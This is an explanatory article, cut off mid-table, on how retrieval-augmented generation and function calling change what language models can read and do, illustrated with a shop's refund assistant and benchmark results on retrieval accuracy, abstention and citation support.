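# Whether retrieval and tool use change what a language model can do in the world

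## What does a language model do by itself, and what is added to it?

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model of text that developers train on very large collections of writing. It takes text as input and produces text that plausibly continues it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such a model, and their developers have added retrieval and tool use. Retrieval looks up material outside the model, such as a company's documents or a web page, and adds it to the model's input. Tool use lets the model write requests that other software carries out, for example to query a database, run a calculation, send an email or pay out money.

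Retrieval and tool use address the same shortcomings. A model's knowledge stops where its training data stops, and Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, add that a model alone struggles with real-time information, exact computation and reliable interaction with external systems. They trace the field from retrieval in 2020, through early models that browsed the web or used a calculator, to models that developers train by trial and reward to use tools over many steps. Products now often combine retrieval with other tools, which makes it easy to credit one with what the other does. A developer can separately adjust what a system can read, what it can change and how much it does without a person's involvement.

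### Text in, text out

In the strict sense, an LLM is a mathematical function. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes its input as a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and its output as a probability distribution over the next token. After "The refund will reach your bank", a model might give "account" a high probability, "within" a lower one and "giraffe" almost none. Software then draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

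*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that a model assigns to a whole text of $T$ tokens, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The software draws tokens in a separate step, with settings that can exclude unlikely tokens or sharpen or flatten the distribution, so one model can produce different replies to the same input.

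Some philosophers object to the phrase "just a next-token predictor". Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that next-token prediction alone cannot explain why a system trained on baseball answers baseball questions well but gives poor advice on whisking an egg. They criticise Shanahan's earlier wording, though he also rejects the reductionist reading of it. Both sides can accept that a model outputs next-token predictions, but they disagree about how to explain its competence.

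Shanahan writes that a bare language model "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". A simple chatbot needs two loops around the model. The inner loop draws tokens until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. People commonly call the whole application "the LLM", and much of the confusion about what language models can do comes from this.

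The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write it as $f(p)\rightarrow a$, a function from a prompt to an answer, whose parameters don't change when it runs. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. The model therefore works only from its trained parameters and its context, which is all the text the software gives it for the next output, including instructions, retrieved passages and the results of earlier requests.

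A language model's output has an external effect, meaning a change outside the model and its context, only if someone or something acts on it. A customer might read a reply and throw away a broken kettle, or a program might read it and issue a payment. If nobody and nothing acts on the sentence "I have refunded your order", it has no external effect and may be false.

### The host program

The host program is the ordinary software around a model that builds its context, reads its output and carries out any action the output requests. Engineers usually call it a harness or a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of "harness" in the literature. Some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the software that runs it. In practice, that software keeps reassembling the scaffold during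 the run, so "host program" here covers both.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, separate what the model proposes from what the harness executes. One output may lead to several actions, or to none. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) makes the same separation with a parser, a small fixed program that extracts a command from the generated text:

$$a_t=\xi(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is everything the model wrote at step $t$, including any reasoning or formatting; $\xi$ is the parser; and $a_t$ is the command that reaches the outside world. A developer can block a request, log it or hold it for a person to review before $y_t$ becomes $a_t$. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) accordingly place approval checkpoints in the harness.

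Retrieval adds text to the model's input. In a retrieval pipeline, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the host program searches a collection and puts the results into the context before the model answers. The search typically ranks passages by a numerical measure of their similarity to the question. In model-directed retrieval, the model's output determines whether a search happens, what it looks for and when it stops.

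A function call is a structured request in the model's output that names a function and supplies its arguments. The developer describes the available functions in advance, the model may write a call to one of them, and the host program runs it and returns the result to the context. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, states that "the model never runs anything on its own," and Google tells developers the same about Gemini. Sometimes the model's provider runs part of the host program, but the model still only writes the request. Anthropic's servers, for example, run web searches and code for its customers, whose applications usually receive the answer together with a record of what ran and what came back.

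A tool is any function that the host program offers to the model, including search. Google lists three uses for the same interface: fetching information, extending the model's abilities with a tool such as a calculator, and taking actions such as creating invoices or sending emails. Requests to look up an order and to pay for it therefore have the same form, a function name and some arguments, but the functions do different things. A read-only tool returns information and should leave the system it queries unchanged, while a write tool should change something, such as a file, a record or a bank balance.

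Developers have moved towards tools that let models directly modify things outside themselves. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that programs use to offer tools and data to models. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of usage that went to tools that make such changes rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated usage from download counts, which don't measure how often models called the tools.

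### One refund request, five assistants

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that the kettle in an $80 order arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop could build the assistant in five ways using the same underlying model.

| Version | What the model reads | Who directs the reading | What its calls can change | Must an employee agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The shop's instructions and the customer's message | Nobody; there is no search | Nothing | No calls to approve |
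| B | The same, plus passages from the refund policy | The host program | Nothing | No calls to approve |
| C | The same, plus results from searches of the policy and the web | The model | Nothing, by design | No |
| D | The same, plus the outcome of any refund call | The model | The customer's refund | Yes, for each refund |
| E | The same as in D | The model | The customer's refund | No |

The step from A to B changes what the model reads but gives the assistant no new way to act on the order. Without the policy, the model can only produce refund terms like those common in its training data, so its reply may give a limit of 14 days when the shop allows 30. In B, the host program inserts a passage with the 30-day limit and a requirement to send a photograph, without any request from the model. The model might still misstate the passage.

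In C, the model decides whether to search and what to search for. It might search the policy for "damaged on arrival", read the result, and then search the web for a recall notice from the kettle's manufacturer. The model "decides" to search only in the sense that its output contains a search call. It can also answer without searching, which B's fixed pipeline does not allow. A web search can return pages that the shop did not write, although the shop could have set up B's pipeline to search the web too. Each search is a function call to a read-only tool, so C involves both retrieval and tool use.

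Assistant D can also issue refunds, if an employee approves them. The host program offers a function, `create_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. When the model writes a call for $80, the host program holds it and shows it to an employee. If the employee approves, the host program passes the request to the payment system, the money moves, and a confirmation enters the context. If the employee refuses, the model receives a refusal and no money moves. Assistants A to C could have written a promise of a refund, but according to Anthropic's page, a model can describe such an action and "only a tool can perform" it.

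D and E differ only in whether a person must approve the call. The model, the function and its arguments are the same, but in E the host program runs the call without waiting. In practice, this can be a very small change. Stein's example is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that skips its requests for permission. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, describes both systems that need human approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and systems that need none, though people may audit their actions afterwards. In E, an audit would take place after the customer had received the money.

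### Grounding, agency and autonomy

Grounding is how well the material supplied to a model supports its answer. An answer can be well grounded and still wrong, for example if it follows a policy page that the shop forgot to update. Agency is what a system can perceive and affect with its tools and data, though authors differ on whether perceiving alone counts. Autonomy is how far a system's design lets it operate without a user's involvement.

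In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that agency and autonomy can vary independently. In their example, a system that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A system that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They treat autonomy as a design decision, which D and E illustrate. The two assistants can affect exactly the same things, and the shop chooses whether their actions go through an employee. The step from B to C is harder to classify, because IMDA counts the freedom to decide when and how to act as autonomy, while Feng and colleagues look at the user's involvement.

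The word "agent" helps little in such cases because it has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents*. They cite OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines them as systems in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Assistant C arguably meets Anthropic's definition, since the model directs its own searches. OpenAI's definition fits E best because it emphasizes independence. Someone told only that the shop has "deployed an agent" therefore cannot tell whether the system can pay out money.

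### Why "more powerful" is several questions

Saying that retrieval or tools make a model "more powerful" can mean that its answers are better supported, that it behaves differently, that it succeeds at harder tasks, that it can affect more outside the conversation, or that it acts with less supervision. The refund assistant shows that one of these can change without another. B will probably describe the policy better than A, but it can do no more about the order. D can move money that C cannot, even if both interpret the policy equally well. E has no ability that D lacks, and if the employee approves every request without reading it, D and E will pay out the same refunds.

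The term "the model" is equally ambiguous. Its parameters are identical in all five versions, which differ only in the host program and the systems it connects to. The model still matters. Reid and colleagues call a harness and scaffold necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, and credit much of the recent progress to training that targets planning and tool use. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tool formats, and its documentation says that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. A shop can give a model write access to a payment system in an afternoon, but the model's skill in using it comes largely from training.

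Test results usually mix what the model does by itself with what is added to it. Zhang and colleagues recorded 52,168 runs on six benchmarks, using four harnesses with four models, plus two systems whose makers supply both the model and the harness. The ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model and from benchmark to benchmark, so a score for "a model with tools" describes a particular pairing of model and harness. They also measured whether a run ended normally with a gradable result, separately from whether it solved the task. Some runs ended normally without solving the task, while others ended abnormally but still earned credit. For example, a refund assistant could close the conversation politely without paying, or it could pay the $80 and crash before telling the customer.

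## How is retrieved material combined with generation, and how far does it make answers factual?

Of the shop's five assistants, only B uses a fixed retrieval pipeline, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They wanted to address the fact that knowledge stored in a model's parameters is hard to revise and inspect. With RAG, a developer can replace a collection of documents overnight, and a reader can open the passage behind an answer.

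Retrieval makes a response factual only if the collection contains the answer, the search finds it, and the model uses it correctly.

### From a collection of documents to a prompt

Most of the work in retrieval-augmented generation happens before anyone asks a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a pipeline into an offline part, which prepares the documents, and an online part, which runs for every question.

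The offline part begins by splitting documents into passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut each Wikipedia article into pieces of 100 words, producing 21 million passages. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but it can split a thought across two chunks. If one chunk of the refund policy ends with "within 30 days of delivery" and the next begins "provided the customer sends a photograph", a search may return the time limit without the condition. Some systems therefore use a language model to find where the subject changes and cut there. Others use "late chunking", in which an encoder processes the whole document before the software computes a representation of each chunk, so each one reflects the surrounding text. Both methods need extra computation.

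The next step is embedding. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts on the same matter get similar vectors. Lewis and colleagues used two copies of BERT, an earlier language model that encodes text, one for passages and one for questions. If $\mathbf{d}(z)$ is the vector of passage $z$ and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ is the vector of question $x$, the weight of the passage is

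$$p(z\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

The expression in brackets is a dot product, which the software computes by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose the search keeps two passages, with dot products of 2.00 and 1.15. Taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives them weights of about 0.7 and 0.3.

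The system embeds the question and looks for the passages with the highest scores. Comparing the question with all 21 million vectors would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an index that finds approximate best matches by examining only some of the vectors.

This kind of search handles paraphrase well, and can match "arrived cracked" to a policy that only mentions "goods damaged in transit". It is less reliable for order numbers, product codes and rare names, where the older method of matching exact words often does better. Tang and colleagues describe a hybrid, which runs both searches and merges their rankings, as a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases. Some pipelines also change the question before searching. One technique uses a language model to write a hypothetical answer and searches with that, since a document usually looks more like an answer than a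 question. This may steer the search towards passages that resemble the invented answer, whether or not the collection supports it.

The system then reranks the passages it found. The first search has to be fast and should miss as little as possible, and it compares vectors computed separately for the passage and the question. A reranker examines a short list of candidates more closely, often by processing the question and passage together, and puts the most useful first. Some pipelines then delete irrelevant sentences or summarise what remains.

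Finally, the host program places the remaining passages in the prompt. Assistant B's context might contain the shop's instructions, two policy passages and the customer's message about the kettle, in that order. The model then generates text one token at a time, as it would without retrieval.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

In the original method, Lewis and colleagues joined the question to each passage separately instead of putting all the passages into one prompt. They ran the model on each combination and averaged the resulting probabilities using the passage weights. They proposed two ways to average. In both formulas, $x$ is the question, $z$ is a retrieved passage, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

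RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer:

$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

RAG-Token allows a different passage to account for each token, so the sum moves inside the product:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

Take the two passages with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and a two-token answer, "30 days". The heavier passage is the shop's current policy, and under it each token has a probability of 0.9. The other is an old notice about sale items, and under it each token has a probability of only 0.2. RAG-Sequence first works out the whole answer under each passage and then averages:

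$$0.7\times(0.9\times0.9)+0.3\times(0.2\times0.2)=0.567+0.012=0.579$$

RAG-Token averages at each token and then multiplies:

$$(0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2)^2=0.69^2\approx0.476$$

RAG-Sequence gives the higher figure because one passage supports the whole answer. When an answer needs both passages, RAG-Token gives the higher figure. If the first token had a probability of 0.9 under the policy and 0.2 under the notice, and the second token had the reverse, RAG-Sequence would give 0.18 and RAG-Token about 0.28.

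Lewis and colleagues saw a similar pattern. RAG-Sequence did slightly better on three of the four sets of questions, but RAG-Token was better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts. For a clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had most of the weight when the model began the title *A Farewell to Arms*, and another when it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, the weights became more even across passages. The model could finish the titles from its own parameters, so it was mixing retrieved and learned knowledge within a single sentence.

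The question encoder and the answering model were trained together on questions and answers alone, with no labels showing which passage was the right one. Today's pipelines usually leave the language model unchanged, and they no longer explicitly weight each passage by its retrieval score. The scores determine only which passages go into the prompt and in what order, and the model's attention mechanism determines how much each passage affects the answer.

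### Fusion-in-Decoder, RETRO and kNN-LM

Retrieved material can also enter at other points. Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, proposed, uses a model with two halves: an encoder that turns input text into vectors and a decoder that writes the answer. The encoder $E$ processes each passage separately, together with the question, and the decoder $D$ then reads all the results at once. With $\tilde p_j$ for the $j$-th passage joined to the question, the answer is

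$$a=D\big([E(\tilde p_1);\dots;E(\tilde p_n)]\big)$$

Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each passage separately, so the encoder's work grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than its square. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised accuracy by 6% on one set of trivia questions and by 3.5% on a set of real Google queries. The order of the passages doesn't affect the result, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out, although it does in an ordinary long prompt.

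*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, which builds retrieval into the network. RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from a database of almost two trillion tokens, along with the text that followed them. Extra layers let the model use this material to predict the next chunk through cross-attention, in which positions in one text draw on the representation of another. The largest RETRO model predicted text about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection, with 25 times fewer parameters. Its developers usually trained RETRO from scratch, but they could also add the layers to an existing model with a shorter round of training.

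The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, leaves the network alone and adjusts its output. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a body of text and stored, for every position, the model's internal vector and the word that came next. When the model later has to predict a word, the system finds the stored positions with the most similar vectors, turns their next words into a probability distribution, and blends it with the model's own:

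$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.1, the neighbours give it 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, then the blend gives it 0.275. That value of $\lambda$ worked best when the stored text came from the model's own training data. When the text came from an unfamiliar field, 0.65 worked better, so the system relied more on what it had looked up. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). Letting it look up similar positions in other books lowered this to 20.47 without further training.

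| Method | Where the retrieved material enters | How several passages combine | What a developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt | The context | The model attends to all of them together | A model that accepts a long enough prompt |
| RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token | The input, one passage per run | A weighted average of probabilities | The model's output probabilities and the retriever's scores |
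| Fusion-in-Decoder | The encoder, one passage at a time | The decoder reads all the encoded passages | An encoder-decoder model and training |
| RETRO | Extra layers inside the network | Cross-attention | A model with those layers and training |
| kNN-LM | The output probabilities | Similar positions vote on the next word | The model's internal vectors and output probabilities |

By 2026, placing passages in the prompt had become the default, according to Tang and colleagues. It requires no change to the model, and companies that use a model only through its provider's interface often have no other choice, because they cannot access its weights or internal vectors. The other methods persist mainly in research on efficiency and accuracy. *REFRAG* (2025), for example, feeds most passages to the model as precomputed, compressed vectors, and a small trained component selects the passages that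 the model receives in full. This shortens the input and the wait for the first word. A more radical approach trains a small set of parameter changes for each document and merges them into the model when the search selects that document, which takes a lot of storage.

### Retrieval changes the probabilities of text

These methods all output a probability for each possible next token. Retrieval changes that distribution from $p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$ to $p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i},R)$, where $R$ is the retrieved material. The formulas of Lewis and colleagues average several such distributions, Fusion-in-Decoder and RETRO compute one with additional input, and kNN-LM blends two. The method that merges a document into the parameters also outputs a probability for each token in the same vocabulary.

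In the shop example, retrieval can make "30 days" much more likely than "14 days" in assistant B's reply. It can also make the sentence "I have refunded your order" more or less likely, but B still has no way to issue a refund. If a host program accepts function calls, retrieved text can also change the probability of those calls, because the model writes them as text.

### How much accuracy improves

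Early results showed a clear gain from retrieval. On questions that people had typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system, whose answering model had 400 million parameters, answered 44.5% correctly. A model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval answered 34.5% correctly, or 36.6% after extra training aimed at facts. Lewis and colleagues also asked people to compare 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues. The raters judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the clue from the same kind of model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

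A more direct test keeps the model fixed and changes only what it reads. *MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,560 questions with matching Wikipedia passages. A model answers each question with no passage, with only a passage that contains the answer (the "oracle" condition), and with that passage mixed with irrelevant ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), which is mainly about harmful questions, also ran 1,000 of the MIRAGE questions on five small open models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both sets of runs.

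| Run by | Model | No passage | Answer passage only | Mixed with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Gemma-3-12B | 5.3 | 90.1 | 30.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 87.8 | 20.4 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 4.2 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
| | Phi-4-14B | 9.6 | 91.9 | 33.3 |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.1 |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 6.6 | 83.0 | 74.2 |
| | Llama-2-70B | 15.8 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
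| | Qwen2-7B | 7.4 | 90.2 | 83.7 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 32.0 | 91.0 | 87.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 45.8 | 91.1 | 87.5 |

Across the five models in the 2026 run, accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 9.6% without a passage, from 82.4% to 91.9% with the answer passage, and from 20.4% to 33.3% with distractors mixed in. Gemma's rise from 5.3% to 90.1% is typical of the group and shows that even a small model can usually read an answer off a page that contains it.

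However, a gain of 80 points is unlikely in ordinary use, because Park and colleagues built the test from questions that Llama-3.1-8B could not answer unaided but answered correctly with a passage. This selection lowers scores without passages and raises scores with them, at least for similar models. GPT-4o, which learned more in training, answered 45.8% unaided, so its gain was about 45 points. The test also covers only questions that a single passage can answer.

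The effect of distractors is much less certain than that of the right passage. Mixing in irrelevant passages lowered scores by 4 to 9 points in the original experiments, but by 56 to 67 points in the 2026 run. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain this gap, since Qwen2-7B scored 83.7% in the earlier mixed condition and its successor, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 24.1% in the later one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe their mixed contexts as keeping "a capped amount of answer-bearing evidence". If the cap sometimes removed the answer, the low scores would be partly due to missing evidence rather than distraction. They also ran each model only once. The 30.2% result is best read as a warning that the details of a pipeline can undo most of the benefit of retrieval, not as the typical effect of irrelevant text.

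These figures measure correctness, which is related to grounding but not the same. A model can answer correctly from its training even when the retrieved passage is useless. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The shop may be happy with such a reply, but nobody can check it against the policy.

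### Missed passages and insufficient context

The oracle condition assumes a perfect search. Park and colleagues also tested eleven real retrievers and measured recall, the share of relevant passages that each one found. Recall ranged from 38% to 72% when a retriever could return only one passage, and from 71% to 96% when it could return five. The retrievers searched a pool of 37,800 passages, far fewer than the roughly 16.5 million from the Wikipedia articles the researchers had started with. A larger collection will usually contain more near-misses that a retriever could return by mistake.

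The choice of retriever affected how many questions GPT-4o answered correctly. With one passage from the weakest of the three retrievers in the main comparison, GPT-4o answered 55% of the questions correctly both from that passage and when given only the oracle passage (the one containing the answer). With five passages from the strongest retriever, the figure was 81%. GPT-4o got another 9% of the questions wrong even when given only the oracle passage, so better retrieval could not have helped with those.

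A search can also return passages that are on the right subject but don't settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if the information in it supports some plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a developer can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has checked.

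Joren and colleagues used a language model to label whether each context was sufficient to answer the question, and its labels matched human ones in 93% of 115 difficult cases. On a standard set of questions that require two to four steps of reasoning, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the dataset supplied the passages. They then sorted the answers by this label and reported three findings about models from 2024.

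Even with sufficient context, the models sometimes failed, and when they did, they gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer. Some of these errors came from questions that required combining several facts or doing arithmetic.

Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain, or decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this decline is welcome, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also answered many questions when the passages did not, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may raise a model's confidence.

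The strongest models answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a model could guess correctly. For others, the passage supplied one step and the model filled in the rest from its training. A rule that blocked every answer with insufficient context would therefore block many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and let the developer choose how cautious the system should be. This raised the share of answered questions that the model got right by 2 to 10%.

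In 2026, models still have difficulty judging when to abstain from answering. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Models also abstained when they had enough information. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, did so on about 12% of the main questions, and some smaller models tended to do so more often. A shop that instructs its assistant to say "I don't know" more often may therefore lose correct answers along with false ones.

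### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A model trained on thousands of refund policies may have learned that 14 days is the usual limit. If the system retrieves a shop's policy that allows 30 days, the model should answer 30. If a typing error in that policy had turned "30" into "3", a person who knew the trade would suspect a mistake. The system has no general way to tell these cases apart, because in both the retrieved text conflicts with what the model learned in training.

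*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of knowledge conflict: between the context and what the model learned, between one passage and another, and within the model's own knowledge, where differently worded questions get different answers. Researchers looking inside models found attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another, which seemed to promote either the context or the learned fact. Later work described in *Memory vs. Context?* found that a head can switch from promoting one to promoting the other when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Turning off a head may therefore not be a reliable way to make a model rely on the passages it is given.

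When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer depends partly on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measured how far such passages moved a model's answer. Models were more resistant when the fact was changeable, either because it varies over time or because people dispute it. Changeability was the best predictor of resistance, ahead of how well known the fact was. This is awkward for retrieval, since people often look facts up precisely because they change. A developer cannot assume that an up-to-date passage about a company's chief executive will displace the name the model learned.

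Learned knowledge also affects which of several conflicting passages a model follows. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested this with passages in different languages. Accuracy was highest when the model's learned answer was correct in both languages and lowest when it was wrong in both, which left the model more susceptible to misleading evidence. So retrieval offers the least protection on subjects the model had already learned wrongly, where a reader might most want it.

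Telling a model to be careful does not reliably stop misleading passages from causing wrong answers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question and had them answer or abstain. In one condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The models should then have abstained, but instructing them to do so failed. The altered passage looks like any other, so a model can hardly detect the change unless it compares the passage with what it learned in training. Two of the study's five methods attempted this comparison by asking the model the same question again without any passages.

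### More passages and longer contexts

Because search is fallible, a system may retrieve more text. This makes the context more likely to contain the answer, but the model then has to find it there. Language models tend to use material near the beginning or end of a long context better than material in the middle. Engineers call this the "lost in the middle" effect, and Tang and colleagues still list it in November 2026 as a reason to rerank and shorten search results.

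Adding more retrieved text helps only up to a point. Joren and colleagues found that increasing the context from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly raised the share of questions with sufficient context, but increasing it to 10,000 added almost nothing. In tests by Park and colleagues, the strongest retriever found more of the relevant passages when it returned five instead of three. Yet the share of questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly from both the retrieved and the oracle passages fell from 66% to 63%, while GPT-4o's share stayed at about 80%. Stronger models are evidently less affected by irrelevant text, but these measurements don't separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of the right passage's position. Fusion-in-Decoder avoids the position problem because it encodes each passage separately, but it still has to sort relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

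### Citations that do not support the claim

Many products attach citations to their answers, which should let readers check the answers against the sources. A citation can fail because the source does not exist, or because it exists but does not support the claim. Retrieval helps most with the first problem, since the system can link to a page it has just fetched. The model can still write a sentence that the linked page does not support.

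*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the citations in long research reports from 14 models. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but for every provider, factual accuracy (whether the page supported the claim) was the weakest of the three measures. Accuracy also fell as the systems searched more deeply, while the links stayed just as good. A reader who only checked that the pages were relevant would miss this decline.

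Estimates of the failure rate vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another test, with 100 tasks drawn from use of the search product Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two tests use different tasks and scoring methods, so the figures don't show a trend. Even at the 94% rate, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that don't support their claims.

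*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as search engines and found that about one in nine answers to health questions cited no sources. The paper interprets this as a sign that the systems answered some questions from training alone. Users may assume that a "search engine" has looked up everything it reports.

A claim can be supported by its citation and still be wrong if the source is wrong, as with the policy page that the shop forgot to update. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

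## How does a function call differ from retrieval in what it can change?

Retrieval changes the text a model reads, and so the text it is likely to write. A function call can also change a bank balance, a file or someone's inbox, if the function is designed to do so and the host program has the necessary access.

### One refund call, step by step

Assistant D, which can issue refunds with an employee's approval, has a function called `create_refund`. Before the model runs, the host program puts a description of this function, known as a schema, into the context. A simplified version might be:

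```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "order_number": "string",
    "amount_in_cents": "integer"
  }
}
```

The schema doesn't include the function's code or any passwords. It also leaves out whether the shop can reverse a refund, so the model has to infer that from the function's name and description.

After the customer's message about the cracked kettle, the model generates a call:

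```json
{"name": "create_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_number": "10482", "amount_in_cents": 8000}}
```

No money has moved yet. The host program extracts the function name and arguments, then checks that the function exists, both arguments are present, and the amount is a whole number. These checks catch malformed calls but miss many mistaken ones. If the model wrote 80 instead of 8000, the call would pass and the customer would receive 80 cents. A careful shop would also check that the order belongs to this customer. In D, the call then waits for the employee.

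Once the employee approves, the host program finds the card payment for order 10482 and sends a request to the payment company. Stripe's *Create a refund*, a page of documentation from one such company, requires the request to identify the original payment and takes the amount in the smallest unit of the currency. The host program includes the shop's secret key, which the model never needs to see. The payment company treats the request as coming from the shop, whether a model, an employee or an old script composed it. The change in the world happens when the payment company's software, acting on the host program's request, checks the key and returns $80 to the customer's card.

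The effect of a function call therefore depends as much on the host program's key as on the call itself. If the shop had given the program a key that could only read payment records, the payment company would have rejected the request and the customer would have got nothing, even though the model wrote the same text.

The host program then adds the confirmation or error message to the context and runs the model again. The model may write a message to the customer about the refund or write another call. Developers call this cycle the function-calling loop. It usually ends when the model replies without a call or when the program reaches a limit. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) allowed up to 40 calls per task in one such loop. When a turn contained no call, the program prompted the model to continue or finish.

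### Search in the same format

A search can go through exactly the same loop. The shop describes a function called `search_policy` with one parameter, `query`, and the model writes:

```json
{"name": "search_policy", "arguments": {"query": "damaged on arrival"}}
```

The host program validates this call, runs it and returns the result, just as it does with a refund. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program sends the same type of message, `tools/call`, in both cases. A log showing that an assistant made 50 tool calls is therefore not enough to tell whether it changed anything. That depends on what each function does, and a function's name is only a clue, since a programmer could write a `get_order` function that also marks the order as reviewed.

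The table compares four ways in which the shop's assistant might send a request to another system.

| | Who chooses the arguments | What information leaves the host program | What should change | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retrieval pipeline | The host program, often by passing on the customer's question | The question, which goes to the search index | Nothing | There is no change to undo |
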